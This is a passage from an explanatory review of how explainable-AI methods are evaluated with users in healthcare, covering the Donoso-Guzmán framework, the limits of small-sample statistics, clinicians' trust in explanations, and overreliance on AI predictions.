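| Explanation design | A chart shows SHAP values for one child at a time | Understanding the explanation, cognitive load, size, structure |
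| Evaluation design | Depends on the three layers above and on how many staff can take part | A final selection from the above |

The second layer includes a warning that if nobody has established how well the model performs, researchers should assess or audit it before they study whether it supports decisions. For an interactive chart, the third layer would add controllability. Many researchers seem to overlook controllability, since only two of the 18 reviewed studies with interactive elements measured it.

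The authors then give five steps for designing the evaluation itself.

1. **Select relevant properties.** The team starts from the usage context, here decision support, and uses the known relations to look for anything missing. Barda and colleagues' study linked cognitive load to usefulness and experience to the preferred design, so the team might add usefulness and domain experience.
2. **Find measurements.** It looks for an existing metric or questionnaire for each property. If there isn't one, it has to develop and validate its own, or ask about the property in interviews.
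3. **Set aside what doesn't need users.** The team can calculate the model's performance and the size of the explanations before it approaches any clinicians.
4. **Prioritise the rest.** Staff who have five minutes can't answer 20 questions. The team ranks the remaining properties by importance and tries out the questions to see how long they take.
5. **Revise the selection.** If too few important properties fit into a short questionnaire, the team should consider a qualitative or mixed study.

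When reporting the results, the team should keep the framework's names for the properties and give separate results for each level of experience.

An evaluation could omit correctness here, as the 2023 readmission example did. The guidance classes correctness as a model-centred property, relevant mainly when the purpose is to validate, audit or improve a model. A team evaluating decision support might reasonably conclude that it can skip the check, although it would be easy to add in step 3.

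The second step is hard because most of the reviewed studies used questionnaires written for that study, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. The review's appendix lists the questions used in the studies, but the authors do not recommend any particular instrument. They avoid the standard scales because these often combine several properties into one score. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the guidelines help researchers in practice.

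### Whether the statistical model is feasible

The 2023 plan was to measure many properties and analyse them together with SEM. The review's figures suggest that few clinical teams could do this, though that is an inference and not a finding of the review.

The first obstacle is small samples. Studies had 34.5 users on average, but a few large ones raise that figure. Of the 41 quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, so the median was at most 16. Only six of those 21 acknowledged their sample size as a limitation. A separate survey of 31 evaluations of clinical decision support, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), put the typical sample at fewer than 25 clinicians. Both reviews found small samples, though they searched three of the same databases and may share some studies.

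SEM needs far more people than this. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Kobsa, who developed the framework's parent, knew SEM was demanding. Their 2011 paper, *A pragmatic procedure to support the user-centric evaluation of recommender systems*, replaces it with simpler methods: t-tests, which compare two averages, and simple correlations. The paper still advises at least 20 users for each version of the system, or 40 for a comparison of two. Even with 20 people in each group, a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about a third of the time.

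The readmission example has 17 properties. If 16 clinicians took part, there would be more variables than people, and the standard method of fitting the model would fail. A smaller model might run, but its estimates would be very imprecise.

The second obstacle is that 76 of the 82 studies tested a single unified system, so SEM could not have estimated the effect of the AI's performance, even with more participants. Only two studies compared several models within the same system. One linked better models to higher satisfaction, and the other to better performance by users. Just four studies compared different XAI methods. Without such comparisons, researchers can study how users' perceptions relate to one another but learn little about which design choices caused them.

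Asking each clinician to judge many cases would help somewhat. If 16 doctors each assessed 20 patients, researchers would have 320 judgements and could vary case difficulty or explanation length between patients. But one doctor's judgements tend to be similar, so these would provide much less information than judgements from 320 doctors. The doctors would also have to answer questions after every case, which limits how many properties the study could cover.

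SEM is still possible in healthcare. The largest quantitative study in the review had 223 participants, more than the first art experiment. Researchers who can recruit patients online, or staff from many hospitals, might be able to fit a model with a few properties. For everyone else, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study over a quantitative one with a handful of users, a change from the 2023 catalogue, which left interviews out altogether. Their counts give this recommendation some support. Qualitative studies covered about five properties on average and mixed studies almost seven, compared with about four in quantitative studies. Researchers can learn from an interview why a nurse ignored a chart, but they can't use it to estimate how much of an explanation's effect on trust passes through understanding. Tests of such effects will probably have to start outside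 hospitals.

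## Does the argument for judging explanations by their users hold, and who has taken it up?

User studies are expensive, especially in hospitals, so the argument for running them needs to be sound. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues make it briefly in the 2023 paper and again in the 2025 review. Put in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People want explanations in order to do something, such as choose a treatment or check a model.
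2. Whether an explanation helps them depends on who they are and on their circumstances, as well as on the model and the explanation.
3. Computational metrics take no account of the person or the circumstances.
4. An evaluation therefore has to include the people who will use the explanation.

The second step has good support from experiments such as the one with heatmaps of dogs. The third is a little too strong, because some metrics do consider some context, such as those that compare an explanation with medical knowledge. In the 2025 review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that researchers can't use ground-truth datasets to evaluate explanations in healthcare. Such a dataset can show whether an XAI method finds the features that a model was built to use, though not whether an explanation helps a doctor. The 2023 catalogue lists a check of this kind under correctness.

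The conclusion also leaves open how often researchers need to involve users. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that many new methods don't need their own user study. Their example is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different prediction ("the risk would have been low if the patient's blood pressure had been normal"). Researchers have already tested this type of explanation with people, so someone who invents a new way to calculate it only has to show that the calculation is correct.

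This would save a lot of clinicians' time, but it is hard to reconcile with another of Sokol and Vogt's points, that results from one setting often don't hold in another. If they are right, earlier tests of counterfactuals on loan applicants are weak evidence about nurses. The same problem affects the argument for user studies, because the more an explanation's success depends on context, the less a study in one hospital applies to another. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' best answer is to find out why an explanation worked, since the cause may hold in a new setting even if the average score does not. Their statistical model is designed to do this, but few clinical teams have enough participants to fit it.

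Neither paper establishes the much stronger claim that an explanation is good because users trust it. The two claims are easy to confuse because the framework comes from research on recommender systems. If someone enjoys a recommended film, the recommendation has largely succeeded, and the viewer is the best judge of that. In medicine, however, a doctor can be very happy with an explanation and still send the wrong patient home.

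### What five medical experts thought of highlighted words

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), which Donoso-Guzmán co-wrote, gives the argument some support. The researchers worked with Epistemonikos, a non-profit whose database helps doctors find medical research. Articles in the database have to be sorted by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The researchers trained a language model, XLNet, to do the sorting, and asked five medical experts to each classify 200 articles with its help.

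The model's explanations came from its attention weights, numbers that control how strongly it draws on each word in a text. Earlier work, some of it by Parra, had proposed using these weights to explain predictions. The interface gave more important words either a darker background, darker text, or a longer bar underneath, while a control condition showed plain text. The experts also saw the probability the model assigned to its answer. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been.

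The classifier was very accurate, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97 out of 1, but only 0.81 on broad syntheses, the hardest category. The experts rated the predicted probability above 4 for every type of article, but they rated the highlights much lower. Highlights shown as bars averaged between 1.57 and 1.75, depending on the type of article, and the best combination of format and article type reached only about 3.

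So an accurate model did not guarantee a useful explanation. The experts also generally found shading more helpful than bars, although a standard principle of visualisation, that people judge lengths more precisely than shades, would have suggested the opposite. Carvallo and colleagues had to ask users to find this out, because all three formats displayed the same kind of weights from the same model, and a metric calculated from the weights alone couldn't have separated them.

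Five people are still very few, and 1,000 ratings from five people contain much less information than 1,000 ratings from different people. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

effective *n* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of ratings, *m* is the number per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With *N* = 1,000, *m* = 200 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample is about 48. The researchers analysed the ratings with a two-way analysis of variance and do not mention any correction for this. The problem is smaller for comparisons between formats if every expert used all of them, because a harsh rater would be harsh about each one.

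The workload scores are noisier. On a standard questionnaire, mental demand averaged 37 with background shading and 46 with plain text, but the standard deviations were around 25. Frustration was slightly lower with plain text. With five participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The ratings also record only perceived usefulness, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. Carvallo and colleagues do not report whether the experts classified articles more accurately or faster with the highlights than without them. The high ratings for the probability are also hard to interpret. A probability doesn't explain a prediction, so the experts may simply have liked knowing how far they could rely on a model that was nearly always right. If their articles resembled the test set, each expert would have seen only about six wrong predictions in 200, too few to show what happens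 when the model fails.

### Trust in the wrong explanation

The experts could see which words the interface highlighted, but not whether the model had relied on them. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights often don't reflect a model's reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defended them under certain conditions. The low ratings could therefore mean that the highlights misrepresented the model, or that they were accurate but of no use to the experts. The ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities because the study includes no check of correctness.

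The most serious objection to relying on users is that they can judge whether an explanation is clear, relevant or plausible, but usually can't compare it with the model's calculation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw conflicting explanations from two XAI methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did.

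The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much, provided the prediction was accurate. Twelve of the 14 talked about whether the tool agreed with their own thinking, and a senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a poor way to check a model, though a sensible way to judge a colleague's reasoning. A model can reach a sensible answer for bad reasons, and an XAI method can then attach good reasons to it.

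Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions in their scenarios, so the interviews don't show what clinicians would do with a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction. The interviews do suggest that many clinicians would not notice a false explanation as long as the tool kept predicting correctly.

Sokol and Vogt warn that a correct but ineffective explanation wastes effort, while an effective but incorrect one can do harm. They also cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people tried to jump the queue at a photocopier by giving a reason. An empty reason, in effect that they needed to make copies, could work nearly as well as a real one. Letting someone use a photocopier is very different from accepting a diagnosis, but the experiment shows that people sometimes respond to the form of an explanation and ignore its content.

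A correct explanation can also do harm if it makes people follow a wrong prediction. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor who decides for herself is right 75% of the time. Without an explanation she follows the AI in 60% of cases, and a persuasive explanation raises this to 90%. All three percentages are the same whether or not the AI is right.

| Correct decisions | Follows the AI 60% of the time | Follows the AI 90% of the time |
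|---|---|---|
| 80 patients the AI gets right | 72 | 78 |
| 20 patients the AI gets wrong | 6 | 1.5 |
| All 100 patients | 78 | 79.5 |

She makes slightly more correct decisions overall, but she now makes the wrong decision for 18.5 of the 20 patients the AI gets wrong, up from 14. The gain also depends on the AI being better than she is. If the AI were right about only 60 patients, the same explanation would cut her correct decisions from 66 to 61.5. Her trust could be equally high in both situations.

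Researchers knew about this problem before the framework existed. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues published *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite the paper, but only for its criticism of proxy tasks, the simplified tasks that stand in for real ones. Its criticism of subjective measures matters more here, because most of the framework's measurements of users' perceptions and experience are questionnaires.

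### How far measuring correctness and performance helps

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues can fairly reply that their framework includes correctness and the user's performance on the task as well as trust. A team that measured all three could find that doctors trusted an explanation that misstated the model's reasons, or that trust rose while decisions got worse. A satisfaction survey would not detect the false explanation, and computational metrics alone would not show how doctors reacted to it.

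The reply works only if researchers take those measurements, which the framework does not require. The framework's own readmission example leaves out correctness, and almost none of the healthcare studies in the review measured it.

Even a team that measured all three properties could miss the harm in the table above, because average performance went up. To find the harm, the team would have to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend this in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They distinguish appropriate reliance from overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

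The framework has no property for any of these, and its definition of reliance leaves out whether relying on the AI is warranted. The 2025 definition of explanation power has the same weakness. In the example above, it would rise just as much for the 20 patients the AI got wrong as for the other 80. The gap looks fixable, since one of the 82 studies already tracked both participants' trust and whether the AI was right in each case.

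Stumpf and colleagues would check correctness before any user study, so that people are asked only about technically sound explanations. The framework's statistical model includes correctness as one of many properties that might affect trust. That is useful for learning whether users notice errors, but it is a bad way to decide whether to deploy a system, because high satisfaction can't make up for a false account of the AI model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues already suggest checking consistency and separability early, and it would make sense to check correctness then too.

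An explanation shouldn't have to be perfect to pass such a check. Sokol and Vogt point out that an underground railway map distorts distances and directions, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. An explanation can likewise simplify a model, as long as it doesn't mislead people about anything that affects their decision. How much simplification is safe depends on the task, so even this technical check requires some knowledge of the users.

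### Who has used the framework

The most extensive use of the 2023 framework is in the 2025 review. The review was a serious test of the framework's definitions, but not an independent one, because three of the framework's four authors also worked on it.

In an outside response, Sokol and Vogt summarise how the framework sorts measurements and note that this makes it easier to choose measures that suit the context. They then propose their own framework. They do not adopt the 30 properties, test the proposed effects or directly criticise the original framework.

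They compare XAI systems to software, which engineers test part by part before testing the whole program. If researchers only test a complete system with users, they can't tell whether a failure came from the algorithm, the chart or the way the interface delivered it. This suggests a criticism of the 2023 framework. Its four explanation elements could support testing each part separately, but the worked example collects all the measurements for one complete system and analyses them together.

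Other recent work on closely related questions does not cite the framework. Rahman and colleagues write that they found no suitable existing framework for the issues their participants raised, so they developed categories from the interviews. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews how designers present explanations and cites Parra and Donoso-Guzmán's 2020 article on art recommendations, but not the 2023 framework. Carvallo and colleagues' study shares authors with the framework but doesn't mention it, and measured only perceived usefulness and workload.

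All of these papers share the framework's concern for users, but none is evidence of independent adoption. A handful of papers can't show how widely researchers use the framework, and user studies designed around it would take years to appear.

Any new framework must also compete with many others. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim and colleagues found that only 19 of 73 user studies applied an evaluation framework that another study in the sample also used. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties.

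Kim and colleagues drew the 30 components of their taxonomy from what user studies had evaluated, whereas Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues based their 2023 framework on published definitions. Kim and colleagues also sorted the components by whether they concern an explanation's quality in context, its effect on how people interact with the AI, or its effect on how well people and the AI perform together. This is simpler to apply than a network of proposed effects, but it gives researchers less help in explaining a result. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues object that reviews like Kim and colleagues' keep proposing new properties without building on earlier definitions. They reused their own definitions in 2025, which is more consistent, but those definitions could become a standard only if other researchers used them too.

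The Dagstuhl participants sought consistency in a different way, by designing experiments that other researchers could reuse. They started from the criteria of Liao and colleagues, which had also informed the readmission example, and found them too technical. They listed trust, reliance, cognitive load, satisfaction and efficiency among the items that were missing or poorly defined, though the 2023 framework already contained all five. The seminar report does not cite that framework, although Sokol, one of the 20 participants, had described it in print a year earlier.

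In one of their designs, a nurse has to choose which of ten patients gets the only free intensive-care bed. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees the AI's ranking and may change the decision. One group of nurses gets no explanation, and two other groups each get a different kind. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers would report performance separately for its right and wrong predictions. Nobody had run the experiment when the report came out, and the report leaves details such as the number of decisions open.

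A design like this is easier to copy than a catalogue of properties, because it includes a task, a comparison group and a way to detect overreliance. Researchers could still use the framework's properties as shared names for what they measure, and its proposed effects as possible reasons why one explanation led to better choices than the other.
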